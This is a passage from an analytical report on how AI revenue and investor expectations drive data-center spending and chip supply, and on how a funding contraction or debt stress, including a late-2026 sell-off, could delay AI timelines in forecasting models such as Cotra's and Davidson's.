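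The revenue figures are uncertain. In October 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue turned out to be $50 billion, about $20 billion less than earlier reports, according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Using the higher figure would lower the 2026 elasticity from 0.50 to 0.45. OpenAI and Anthropic also count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and OpenAI records only its own share, so the combined total rises when such customers switch from OpenAI to Anthropic, even if nobody spends more.

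The table has only three usable growth rates, all from the same boom, so their similarity is weak evidence that the elasticity is stable. AI revenue didn't fall in any of those years, so the data can't show whether investors cut spending as readily as they raise it.

### Revisions to spending plans

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by looking at how companies change their plans after news. A plan made in January already accounts for what the company expected that year, so a later revision should mostly reflect surprises.

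Within a single quarter, investment barely responds to revenue. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the big cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion on capital expenditure in the first quarter, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the actual figure at $156.1 billion. During those three months, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic nearly doubled, from $30 billion to about $55 billion a year. Even if the whole revenue increase was a surprise, the elasticity of investment with respect to revenue is 0.01. Such a small response would make sense if companies order chips and buildings months ahead.

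The response is larger over half a year. Fitzgerald's figures imply that in January the four largest companies planned to spend about $645 billion in 2026 (using the midpoints of the ranges and an estimate for Microsoft), and that by July they planned to spend $733 billion, 14% more. But by July they had already spent about $305 billion. If the first half went as planned, they raised their plans for the second half from $340 billion to $428 billion, an increase of 26%.

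The unexpected part of the revenue growth is harder to estimate. Revenue grew 3.5-fold between the start of the year and August. If the companies had expected it to triple over the full year, they would have expected 1.9-fold growth by the end of July, so revenue was about 84% higher than expected and the elasticity is 0.37. If they had expected no growth, which is unrealistic, the elasticity is 0.18. It could also be above 0.37, because the companies would have been less surprised if they had expected revenue to more than triple. On the other hand, the elasticity would be lower if part of the revision reflects higher equipment prices or good news about AI other than revenue.

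The October revisions show why the reason for a change matters. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion just as it reported 48% growth in its cloud business, Azure. Taken literally, this implies a negative elasticity, but the company blamed late deliveries from outside suppliers. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying that demand still exceeded supply. When supply limits investment, extra revenue can't raise it in the short run.

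Alphabet and Amazon didn't change their 2026 spending plans in the same week, although both missed analysts' forecasts and had negative free cash flow (the cash left after capital expenditure). Both told investors to expect considerably more spending in 2027. Their shares fell sharply afterward, so these plans aren't evidence of how companies respond to a falling share price. They suggest that one disappointing quarter isn't enough to change spending the companies have already committed.

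The DeepSeek shock of January 2025 was a larger test. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released a reasoning model nearly as good as the best American ones, apparently after training it for far less money, and on January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17%. In early February, Alphabet still announced plans to spend about $75 billion that year, and Amazon about $100 billion. According to Wachter and Wachter, Alphabet spent $91 billion, up from $53 billion in 2024, and Amazon spent $132 billion, up from $83 billion.

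Cheaper training can affect investment in two opposite ways. A developer needs fewer chips for a given result, but AI also becomes worth using for more things. Total spending could therefore rise even if companies responded strongly to both effects, so a rise doesn't show that investment is unresponsive to news about capability. Without a similar group of companies that the news didn't affect, nobody can tell how much Alphabet and Amazon would have spent otherwise.

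### Model releases and share prices

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) compares companies by their exposure to AI, measured by how closely a company's share price follows weekly growth in AI use on OpenRouter, a platform that connects users to more than 400 AI models. The paper is mainly about hiring, but it also finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to general AI use is associated with about 9.15% higher growth in capital expenditure. Exposure to AI agents in particular has no significant link to investment once the researchers account for general exposure.

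A modeler can't turn the 9.15% into an elasticity, because a standard deviation of exposure doesn't correspond to any particular gain in capability or revenue. The sample also covers listed companies in every industry, most of which use AI but don't build data centers for it. And if capital moves from less exposed companies to more exposed ones, the difference in investment between them grows even though total investment doesn't change. The result is evidence that investment rises more where investors expect AI to help, but it is little help in estimating the size of the effect.

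Share prices respond to capability within days. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, find that the companies with the most AI exposure outperform those with the least by 1.7% over the five days around a release from a leading developer. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduces the difference to 0.9%, which is only marginally significant. If investment followed share prices one for one, a typical release would change the relative investment of the two groups by 1% or 2%. Releases are frequent, so these changes could add up. But the gap between the groups also widens by 0.34% a week when there are no major releases, which suggests that much of the change in expectations has other causes or happens gradually.

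### Estimates from other industries

*When Does the Market Matter?* (Baker, Stein and Wurgler, 2003) found that investment was almost three times as sensitive to share prices in the companies most dependent on selling shares as in those least dependent. The direction of this effect is probably the same in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic need outside money far more than Microsoft does, so a single elasticity for the whole industry is likely to be too low for the developers and too high for the cloud companies.

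Estimates of how investment responds to cash flow are closer to a revenue elasticity. In *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (1988), Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen found that, among American manufacturers, an extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 46 cents of additional investment at companies that paid low dividends and 23 cents at those that paid high ones. Multiplying these figures by the ratio of cash flow to investment converts them to elasticities. If investment is 80% of cash flow, the elasticities are 0.58 and 0.29.

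Those figures have the same problem as the AI data, since high cash flow can also signal good prospects. Fazzari and his coauthors thought the difference showed that low-dividend companies had trouble raising money. Kaplan and Zingales (1997) examined the same low-dividend companies more closely and found that the ones with the easiest access to funds had the strongest link between cash flow and investment. A high elasticity is therefore not proof that revenue limits what a company can spend.

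Drug research offers a better natural experiment, because population aging changes the market for a medicine for reasons unrelated to research. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used such changes in the United States to estimate that a 1% larger potential market brings 4% to 6% more new drugs. Dubois and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used sales data from several countries and estimated 0.23%. Even with a good source of outside variation, the estimates from two careful studies of one industry differ by a factor of about 20.

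Both studies measure the number of new drugs, whereas a timeline model needs dollars of investment. Patents also let drug companies keep much of the value of a discovery, while AI companies soon pass much of theirs on to customers. This is a reason to expect AI companies to respond less to market size than drug companies do. But serving a growing market takes more chips, even with an existing model, which could make AI companies' response stronger.

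### A range for modelers

The evidence supports different elasticities over different periods:

| Time after a change in revenue | Defensible elasticity of capital expenditure |
|---|---|
| Same quarter | 0 to 0.1 |
| Six months to a year | 0.1 to 0.4 |
| Several years | 0.3 to 1 |

For the longest period, 0.5 is a reasonable central value. The crude estimate of 0.40 is too low for AI-specific spending because the early totals include so much other investment. Subtracting $150 billion gives 0.7, which is too high because some of that growth came from expectations and from investment raising revenue. The lower end of the range is close to the estimates that subtract the earlier trend. For developers' own spending on computation, the range could start at about 0.5.

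The upper end is theoretical and comes from Wachter and Wachter's break-even rule, which keeps AI capital proportional to AI revenue and so makes the long-run elasticity 1. Investment has grown more slowly than revenue so far partly because it started well above revenue. If the elasticity stayed at 0.40, yearly capital expenditure would exceed AI revenue until revenue reached about $2.6 trillion. Before revenue reaches that level, companies will probably need more capacity to serve more customers, and the elasticity should move toward 1 unless chips get cheaper fast enough to prevent it.

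Spending paths differ widely across this range. If AI revenue triples every year, investment grows 39% a year with an elasticity of 0.3, 73% with 0.5 and 200% with 1. Adding this response to a trend that already includes the recent boom would count the same growth twice, so the trend should come from years before AI revenue mattered, such as 2020 to 2023.

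## How fast extra money becomes extra computing power

Investors can double a budget much faster than chip makers can double their output. When chips are scarce, part of any extra spending only raises their price, so AI's success increases computing power less than it increases spending.

Suppose spending on AI chips doubles in a year, and the extra demand raises the price of a given chip by 25%. Buyers then get 2 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 times as much computation, an increase of 60% instead of 100%. Measured in logarithms, 68% of the growth in spending becomes computation (ln 1.6 ÷ ln 2) and the other 32% goes to higher prices.

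The split depends on the elasticity of supply e, the percentage by which chip makers raise output when the price rises 1%:

share of spending growth that becomes computation = e ÷ (1 + e)

In the example, e is about 2.1. If chip makers couldn't raise output at all, e would be zero and the extra money would only raise prices. To get from AI revenue to computation, a modeler has to multiply the share of extra spending that buys more computation by the elasticity of investment. If that elasticity is 0.5, tripling AI revenue raises investment by 73%, but with a share of 68%, it raises purchases of computation by only 45%.

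In the formula for effective compute, higher chip prices appear as lower FLOP per dollar. A model that lets spending respond to revenue but takes FLOP per dollar from its past trend will therefore predict too much computation whenever demand surges. (*GATE* deals with this through its adjustment costs.)

New chips also add only gradually to the computation already installed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of computation tripled in 2025. If buyers had received 60% more new computation that year, the stock at the end of the year would have been 40% larger.

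### Davidson's evidence on chip supply

Davidson's figure of 22% a year after wake-up is an estimate of how fast the world could make more chips if it was trying very hard. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses four rough guides, with growth in continuous rates:

| Guide | Growth | Range Davidson took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip industry revenue | 6% (2012–2020), 18% (2018–2020) | 5–20% |
| TSMC's revenue | 14% (2011–2021), 29% (2019–2021) | 15–30% |
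| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a chip factory (2 to 5 years) | 14–35%, if the number of factories doubles in that time | 10–25% |

He found industry revenue the least informative, because limited demand had held it back. The midpoints of the other three ranges (22.5%, 25% and 17.5%) average about 22%.

None of the three is a close match. TSMC can grow by taking customers and engineers from its rivals, which the industry as a whole can't do. TSMC's workforce was also growing only 8% a year, and Davidson doubted output could grow 30% a year for long without faster hiring. Wartime governments converted existing factories to munitions, but nobody can convert an ordinary factory to make advanced chips. The last guide assumes each existing factory can help build another, which Davidson thought was aggressive. These problems mostly suggest 22%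 is too high, but only the munitions figures come from a time when buyers wanted almost unlimited output.

Davidson can reasonably ignore price changes if factories are the bottleneck, because a bidding war changes who gets the chips and what they pay, but not how many there are. If the number of chips grows 22% a year and prices grow 20%, spending grows about 46%, but computing power grows only as much as it would have with flat prices.

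Prices still matter elsewhere in Davidson's model. He assumes that once AI can do a task, it will do it more cheaply than a person, based on his estimate that renting enough chips to match a human brain costs about $10 an hour. If scarcity tripled the rent, some low-paid work would no longer be worth automating. He acknowledges in a footnote that heavy demand could push prices back up, and that he hasn't analyzed by how much. Higher prices would also mean that the world had fewer chips when it reached his spending ceiling.

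One of his open questions is how long doubling chip production would take if people were willing to spend trillions of dollars on it. He wondered whether some steps, such as growing a crystal for months, have a minimum duration, and suggested asking someone at TSMC, Intel or Samsung.

### Longer projects and investment in stages

Construction takes time even for a buyer who can pay any price. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how the lead time, from planning a project to using it, grows with a developer's investment in computation:

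| Main constraint | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

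These waits limit growth when investors fund computation in stages. If every stage is ten times as large as the one before,

yearly growth in computation = 10^(1 ÷ lead time in years)

Computation grows 3.2-fold a year with a lead time of two years, but only 1.6-fold a year with a lead time of five years, even if investors have plenty of money.

Epoch AI estimates that a trillion-dollar cluster would come five years late. The estimate starts from OpenAI's stock of computing hardware, which was probably worth more than $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year.

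The five-year delay depends heavily on the initial lead time. Suppose growth is inversely proportional to the lead time, which lengthens by a year with every tenfold increase. An initial lead time of one year then gives a delay of about five years. An initial lead time of two years, the low end of Epoch AI's range for a project of that size, gives about two and a half. Epoch AI is also inconsistent about the added wait, since its discussion of uncertainties starts from eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year and says the true figure could be four months. Under the same rule, halving the added wait halves the delay.

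Lead times can shrink: Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Developers can apply for permits before they have raised the money, and they can open a large site one building at a time. A government could pay for many stages at once, and AI or robots might eventually speed up design and construction. Epoch AI considered these possibilities and still expected a slowdown. Some projects take longer than it estimated, such as Meta's Hyperion data center, which has a lead time of four to five years.

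The argument applies to a developer's total computation, not to its largest training run. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two by taking a larger share of the total. A timeline model that applies the slowdown directly to training budgets would therefore start it too early.

So far, growth in the largest sites hasn't slowed as they have become more expensive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The two datasets, which count somewhat different facilities, don't yet capture the effect of the longest lead times. If a chip maker decided in 2024 to build a factory because of the AI boom, the factory would probably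 not open until 2028 or 2029.

### More chips and better chips

Growth in chip supply has slowed since 2023. In that year, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold, as buyers rushed to get Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further within that period, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had no recorded sales by July 2026.

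These rates can't be compared directly with Davidson's 22%, which covers the number of chips but not improvements in their design. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates make it possible to separate the two. The table adds up those estimates for the first nine months of 2024 and of 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Continuous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 6.0 million | 7.7 million | 1.3-fold | 25% |
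| Spending on chips | $73 billion | $135 billion | 1.8-fold | 61% |
| Computing power, in H100 equivalents | 3.4 million | 9.7 million | 2.8-fold | 104% |

Better chips accounted for about three quarters of the growth in computing power. The number of chips grew 25%, which seems to support Davidson's estimate, but this count understates how much more the industry produced because the typical chip in 2025 was also a bigger product. Nvidia's B300, for example, has twice the memory of its H200, and Epoch AI prices it at $43,000, compared with $25,000 for the H200. Spending may overstate the increase in production, since part of the higher price could be profit.

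Packaging capacity is a physical measure of chip supply, because most advanced AI chips go through a process at TSMC that joins the processor to its memory. Epoch AI cites estimates that TSMC could package 35,000 to 40,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold the chips) a month at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 a month a year later. The midpoints give a continuous growth rate of 62% a year, almost the same as the growth in spending. The supply of AI chips therefore seems to have grown nearly three times as fast as Davidson expected. Growth has probably stayed well above his rate in 2026, since dividing 2.5-fold growth in computing power by the usual 1.49-fold improvement in performance per dollar leaves 1.7-fold growth, or a continuous rate of 52%.

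How much computing growth comes from more chips rather than better chips can change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips rose about 65% in number from the second to the third quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled. Most of that growth came from more chips.

Davidson's rate could still be right for a later period. The four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. When they need more processors, they can outbid the makers of phones and PCs instead of waiting for new factories. If AI's use of this production grew 60% a year while factories expanded 22%, AI would take all of it after about five and a half years, and its growth would then fall to 22%. Growth would start to slow earlier,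 because the other buyers would pay more to keep their remaining supply.

### Where the shortages are

Extra spending can remove one bottleneck in AI chip production within a year or so, but another can then limit output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and how memory became scarce after TSMC added packaging capacity and that shortage eased. All three major suppliers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out by May 2026. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 and advanced processors to become a more serious constraint over the next few years.

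Nobody has a good measure of how much recent spending went into higher prices. Epoch AI's sales estimates use one fixed price for each chip model, so they don't capture price increases for the same chip. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Some of that money may have gone to higher memory prices, but newer chips also contain much more memory. The 25% price rise in the example at the start of this section is therefore only an illustration.

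Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix, including the machines that print the circuits. This spending adds no computing power at first, but it raises supply once the lines open. The elasticity of supply should therefore be low in the first year after a surge in spending and higher later. A modeler could, for instance, let half of spending growth become computing power in the first year and raise the share toward 100% over the next four or five years.

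Chips also need buildings and electricity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when they are delivered, which can be some time before they run in a data center, so a power shortage could limit usable computing power while sales kept growing. AI draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. But power hasn't stopped the fastest-growing developers so far. OpenAI tripled its data center power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025.

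Local opposition, often over electricity bills and water, can delay or block a data center. A developer that loses a site can usually look for another, so opposition in a few places mainly adds cost and time. If many places refused at once, they could limit total data center capacity, and higher spending would do little to raise it.

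## Funding that contracts when returns disappoint

The feedback between AI's returns and its funding can also shrink both. If AI earns less than investors hoped, they lower their expectations and supply less money. Developers then improve their models more slowly, and the next year's revenue disappoints as well.

How far this spiral goes depends on how strongly funding and revenue affect each other. Suppose a 1% fall in revenue lowers investment by 0.5%, and a 1% fall in investment eventually lowers revenue by 0.8% (a made-up figure). A loss of confidence halves budgets. Revenue then ends up 43% below its old path, which cuts budgets by another 24%, and so on. In logarithms, the rounds add up to

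total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.8)

so budgets end up more than two thirds below their old path instead of half. The spiral dies out because the product of the two responses, 0.4, is below 1. If it were 1 or more, funding would keep shrinking until something outside the loop stopped it. The 0.5 comes from data on a boom, so it may not hold in a slump.

### Which models allow a contraction

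Cotra's fixed spending schedule can't contract when returns disappoint. Users of the AI Futures Model can enter a falling compute path, but they have to set the timing of the fall in advance, so it doesn't depend on what AI is earning by then.

Davidson's rule appears only to accelerate spending. Simulated AI never loses abilities, so it stays past the 6% threshold once it gets there, and Davidson describes no mechanism that would return investors to their earlier behavior. At worst, a training budget grows only as fast as world spending on computation, about 20% a year.

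The reinvestment and expected-returns rules allow spending to fall, but neither includes lenders, who can force a company to cut back when it would rather keep building.

*GATE* comes close to allowing a contraction in AI funding. With its uncertainty option switched on, the planner makes a separate plan for each set of automation limits that still fits the evidence, and some of those plans presumably include sharp spending cuts if automation stalls. But AI in the simulation always reaches full automation, so the planner never makes those cuts. A modeler could fix this by making one of the lower limits the true one, but the model would still leave out financial pressure because it has no interest rates.

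### How disappointment reaches budgets

A change in expectations can have a large effect on investment, because investment pays for changes in the stock of capital. In the break-even model of Wachter and Wachter, the big technology companies' spending plans imply a 2.7-fold jump in AI productivity. If the companies built for that jump and then learned that it was only 1.35-fold, they would want half as much capital. With 25% of it wearing out each year, they would buy nothing for about 2.4 years, even though AI would still be more productive than before the boom. In practice, companies would find out gradually, before they had built everything, so the cut would be smaller.

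In *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, published by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Stefan Hepp, who teaches there, gives two examples of news that could lower expectations. In July 2026, a Chinese laboratory released a free model nearly as good as the leading American ones, and US lawmakers proposed giving the government power to shut down the most powerful models. Either could reduce demand for paid AI capacity.

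Debt spreads a loss of confidence, since a borrower may need new loans just to keep what it has already built. Until 2024, the largest technology companies paid for most of their capital spending out of the cash their businesses generated. According to Hepp, the five biggest cloud companies then issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and they passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026. His estimates of AI infrastructure debt come to roughly $1.1 trillion:

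| Type of debt | Amount | What could make lenders pull back |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds of the big cloud companies | $520 billion | Buyers demand higher interest |
| Loans for data centers and other projects | $250 billion | The tenant's credit weakens, or the loan comes due |
| Private credit (loans from investment funds) | $200 billion | The funds struggle to raise money |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | The collateral loses value |
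| Loans secured by chips and similar assets | $35 billion | Used chips sell for less than expected |

Suppose a data center is worth $10 billion and its owner has borrowed 75% of that, or $7.5 billion. If the value falls to $7 billion by the time the loan comes due, a lender with the same 75% limit will offer only $5.25 billion. The owner has to find the other $2.25 billion elsewhere and can't spend that money on new chips.

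*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes deals in which companies borrow more than 75% of a project's value. Meta sold 80% of its Hyperion data center project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture raised $27 billion of debt for a project worth about $30 billion. A 10% fall in the project's value would wipe out the owners' stake. Meta will rent the site through five consecutive four-year leases. If it leaves early and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta has to make up the difference.

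The guarantee protects the lenders, but it could require Meta to make a large payment during a slump, when Meta would be least able to find other tenants or buyers. Van Nieuwerburgh cites an estimate from the rating agency Moody's that the big cloud companies have $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion doesn't appear on their balance sheets. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026).

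The big cloud companies face little immediate pressure to refinance. Most of their 2025 bonds run for more than five years, according to BIS. In PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026), an analyst who had worried about many data center loans coming due at once was less worried after developers began selling bonds, but he still saw a mismatch between the debts and the assets behind them. Smaller companies with short-term loans secured by chips are more exposed.

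Falling share prices matter most to companies that sell shares to pay for computation. A developer valued at $1.25 trillion can raise $62.5 billion by selling 5% of itself, but if its valuation halves, the same stake raises only half as much. Share prices also affect borrowing. Hepp's working paper, *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026), explains that a company's valuation is supported by customers' long-term commitments to buy computing, and that a higher valuation lets it borrow more to build more. If investors doubt those commitments, valuations fall, borrowing gets harder and refinancing becomes riskier.

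Hepp expects trouble to appear as a series of refinancing problems and delayed projects, not as a banking crisis like that of 2008. In his stress test, AI-related shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value, but lenders lose only $60 billion to $140 billion, mostly at investment funds outside the regulated banking system. Whether lenders keep making new loans matters more for AI timelines than how much they lose.

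Suppliers also provide credit, and they are likely to withdraw it when their own sales weaken. Nvidia has agreed to buy computing capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave can't sell, under a $6.3 billion deal. Broadcom has promised to cover lenders' losses on chips it makes for Anthropic, but Hepp points out that a slump in AI would weaken Broadcom just as lenders asked it to pay. Supplier credit can shrink even in a boom. In August 2026, Nvidia cut its proposed guarantee for an OpenAI data center in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion, according to *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026).

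### The telecommunications crash and an earlier AI retreat

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s ended in a contraction of this kind. Wachter and Wachter put peak investment at about 1.5% of US GDP, compared with 2.4% for AI investment in 2026. American network operators invested roughly $120 billion in 2000 and less than $60 billion in 2003. Internet traffic was still about doubling every year, but many companies had planned for much faster growth. WorldCom and Global Crossing had borrowed heavily to build and buy networks, and both went bankrupt in 2002 after investors stopped funding them.

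The fiber stayed in the ground, and new owners who had bought networks for a small fraction of their original cost later used them to carry the growing traffic. A Singaporean company, for example, paid $250 million for a majority stake in Global Crossing, which had owed about $12 billion.

AI chips wouldn't last through a long slump nearly as well as fiber. Fiber can work for decades, while Hepp says faster chips displace existing ones every two or three years. At the 30% annual rate of wear in *GATE*, half of today's computing capacity would be gone in about two years without new purchases. Buildings and power connections last longer, but they make up only about a third of the cost of an AI data center in Van Nieuwerburgh's example. He estimates that a 200-megawatt site costs $2.6 billion for the building and power and $5.6 billion for the equipment inside.

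Old chips can still be valuable when computing is scarce. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that prices for CoreWeave's older chips rose 30% to 50% in one quarter of 2026. In a slump, these prices would probably fall, since many companies would be trying to rent out or sell chips at the same time.

AI research has lost funding before. In 1971, the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, started a five-year program to build computers that understand speech, at about $3 million a year. By 1976, a system at Carnegie Mellon University called Harpy met the target of a 1,000-word vocabulary, but it could handle only a very restricted set of sentences. The agency declined to fund a planned second phase and didn't return to speech research on a large scale until the mid-1980s.

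The knowledge survived, and researchers went on to use Harpy's method of keeping only the most promising guesses at each step, along with statistical methods that Carnegie Mellon researchers had developed in the same period. They also returned to much better computers, because other customers had paid for a decade of progress in chips. A slump in AI would slow chip progress more today, because AI is the main reason to develop many of the most advanced chips.

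### The sell-off of late 2026

AI shares began to fall in October 2026. Data center and cloud companies lost value in the middle of the month after the bank Barclays issued a downgrade and the research firm Gartner warned about AI spending, according to *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom* (Kobie, 2026). On October 30, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes this partly to plans by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) to spend up to $828 billion that year. Four of the five had spent more on capital in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

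The worst day was November 5, two days after American voters backed limits on data centers. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). During the day, the chip makers Micron and AMD were each down about 14%, and CoreWeave was heading for a two-day loss of 18% (Oreskovic, 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). CoreWeave regained much of its loss the following week after reporting strong results.

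A fall in share prices is a contraction in funding only if companies also spend less, and no large AI company appears to have cut its spending plans because of the sell-off. Microsoft had lowered its 2026 plan by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion in the same round of results, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). OpenAI's finance chief told Reuters after the election that the company would go ahead with its data center expansion (*OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep*, 2026).

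The debt market gives better evidence of a contraction, and it weakened before share prices did. Worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). A few large deals can cause wide swings in monthly figures like these. But *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reports that banks were also pulling back by mid-October.

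By late October, yields on some AI infrastructure debt had reached double digits, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). The largest technology companies still raised tens of billions of dollars that same week. But the cost of insuring against default rose sharply for Oracle and Broadcom, so lenders were becoming choosier about large borrowers too.

Analysts have lowered their spending forecasts even though the companies haven't cut their plans. 何 (2026) reports in *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* that in December Bloomberg Intelligence lowered its forecast of specialist AI cloud companies' spending through 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, because of trouble with construction, permits and financing. Bloomberg Intelligence expects capital expenditure, including that of the big cloud companies, to grow about 40% in 2027 but only 7% to 9% in 2028.

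Meanwhile, customers wanted more computing than suppliers could provide. CoreWeave's chief executive said the company was largely sold out through 2027. Thoelcke also reports that Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and was renewing expired contracts at 20% higher prices. The sell-off therefore shows that funding for weaker companies can tighten even while demand is strong, because lenders doubt that the revenue will arrive soon enough to repay them. It doesn't show how investors react when AI lacks customers.

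### How long a contraction delays AI

If budgets fall to a fraction f of their old path and then grow as fast as before,

delay = ln(1/f) ÷ g(effective compute)

Under assumptions like Cotra's, budgets double every 2.5 years, and spending, chips and algorithms each add about 28% a year to effective compute, or 84% in total. A lasting halving of budgets would then delay effective compute growth by about 0.8 years (0.69 ÷ 0.84). At the recent rate of 275% a year, the delay would be only three months. However, that rate includes budgets growing 3.5-fold a year, and investors who had just lost money probably wouldn't return to that pace.

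The delay is longer if algorithm research also depends on compute, as in the model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, because a cut in compute then slows algorithmic progress too. At Cotra's rates, compute grows 56% a year and algorithms improve half as fast, so halving compute eventually leaves algorithms about 29% less efficient than they would have been. This raises the delay from 0.8 to 1.2 years. The extra delay builds up over several years, because developers keep the algorithms they already have.

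| What happens to funding, with effective compute otherwise growing 84% a year | Delay |
|---|---|
| Budgets halve, but weaker demand makes chips 25% cheaper | 0.5 years |
| Budgets halve | 0.8 years |
| Budgets stop growing for three years | 1.0 years |
| Budgets halve, and algorithms depend on compute | 1.2 years |
| Budgets halve and then fall further through the revenue spiral described above | 1.4 years |
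| Budgets fall by half over three years instead of growing, as in telecommunications | 1.8 years |
| Budgets fall through the revenue spiral, and algorithms depend on compute | 2.1 years |

A telecommunications-style fall causes a longer delay than a simple halving because developers also miss three years of growth. Three years without growth would alone cause a slightly longer delay than a halving, so investors can cause a substantial delay without withdrawing money. All these figures assume that budgets never catch up with their old path. If they did, the largest training run would soon be as big as it would have been anyway, and the only lasting loss would be in research.

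### Whether other funders would step in

A contraction would cause less delay if profitable companies or governments replaced the investors who left. Van Nieuwerburgh gives a version of this argument, in which strong demand, rich cloud companies and AI's strategic importance to governments sustain funding.

The cloud companies have room to borrow. At the end of 2025, Meta's debt was only 4% of its capital, with its shares counted at market value. About $515 billion is missing from Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast for specialist cloud companies, or roughly $130 billion a year over four years. The five companies with plans for $828 billion could cover that yearly amount by spending 16% more.

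But Bloomberg Intelligence also lowered its forecasts for Microsoft and Amazon, by 11% and 2%, so its analysts don't seem to expect this. Microsoft's operations brought in almost $183 billion in its latest fiscal year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, and it plans to spend about $170 billion on capital in 2026. It would have to borrow to spend much more, and shareholders might prefer cuts. On one day in September, shares of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose while Nvidia's fell. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, explains that investors were favoring companies that could profit by spending less on AI.

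Governments could pay for very large training runs if they chose to. Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP would be about $315 billion today, roughly a third of what the United States spends on defense. International rivalry has revived public funding before. In the early 1980s, the United States and Britain both increased funding for AI and advanced computing after Japan announced a large program. But governments also cut funding when results disappoint, as DARPA did with speech research.

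Funders could replace the money for the largest training runs much more easily than money for the whole industry. A $4 billion run would take about 0.5% of the five companies' planned spending for 2026, so a company that still believed in AI could keep funding it by cutting deeply elsewhere. The company would probably have fewer chips for experiments and customers, which would slow algorithm research and revenue growth even if its largest runs kept growing.

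## How much the feedback changes arrival dates

The best-known comparison between a fixed training budget and a responsive one dates from 2023. With the same distribution for the computation required, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model gave a median of 2043 for AI that could readily do all cognitive work, and Cotra's biological anchors model gave 2053. Most of the ten-year difference has causes other than spending that responds to AI's progress.

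Both dates are now outdated as forecasts. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The 2023 comparison is still useful because it changes how the inputs grow while keeping the requirement fixed.

### Where the ten years come from

Davidson gives rough sizes for the main differences between his model and Cotra's:

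| Change from Cotra's model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms, and enlarges the economy | about 6 years earlier |
| Developers use running computation in place of training | about 5 years earlier |
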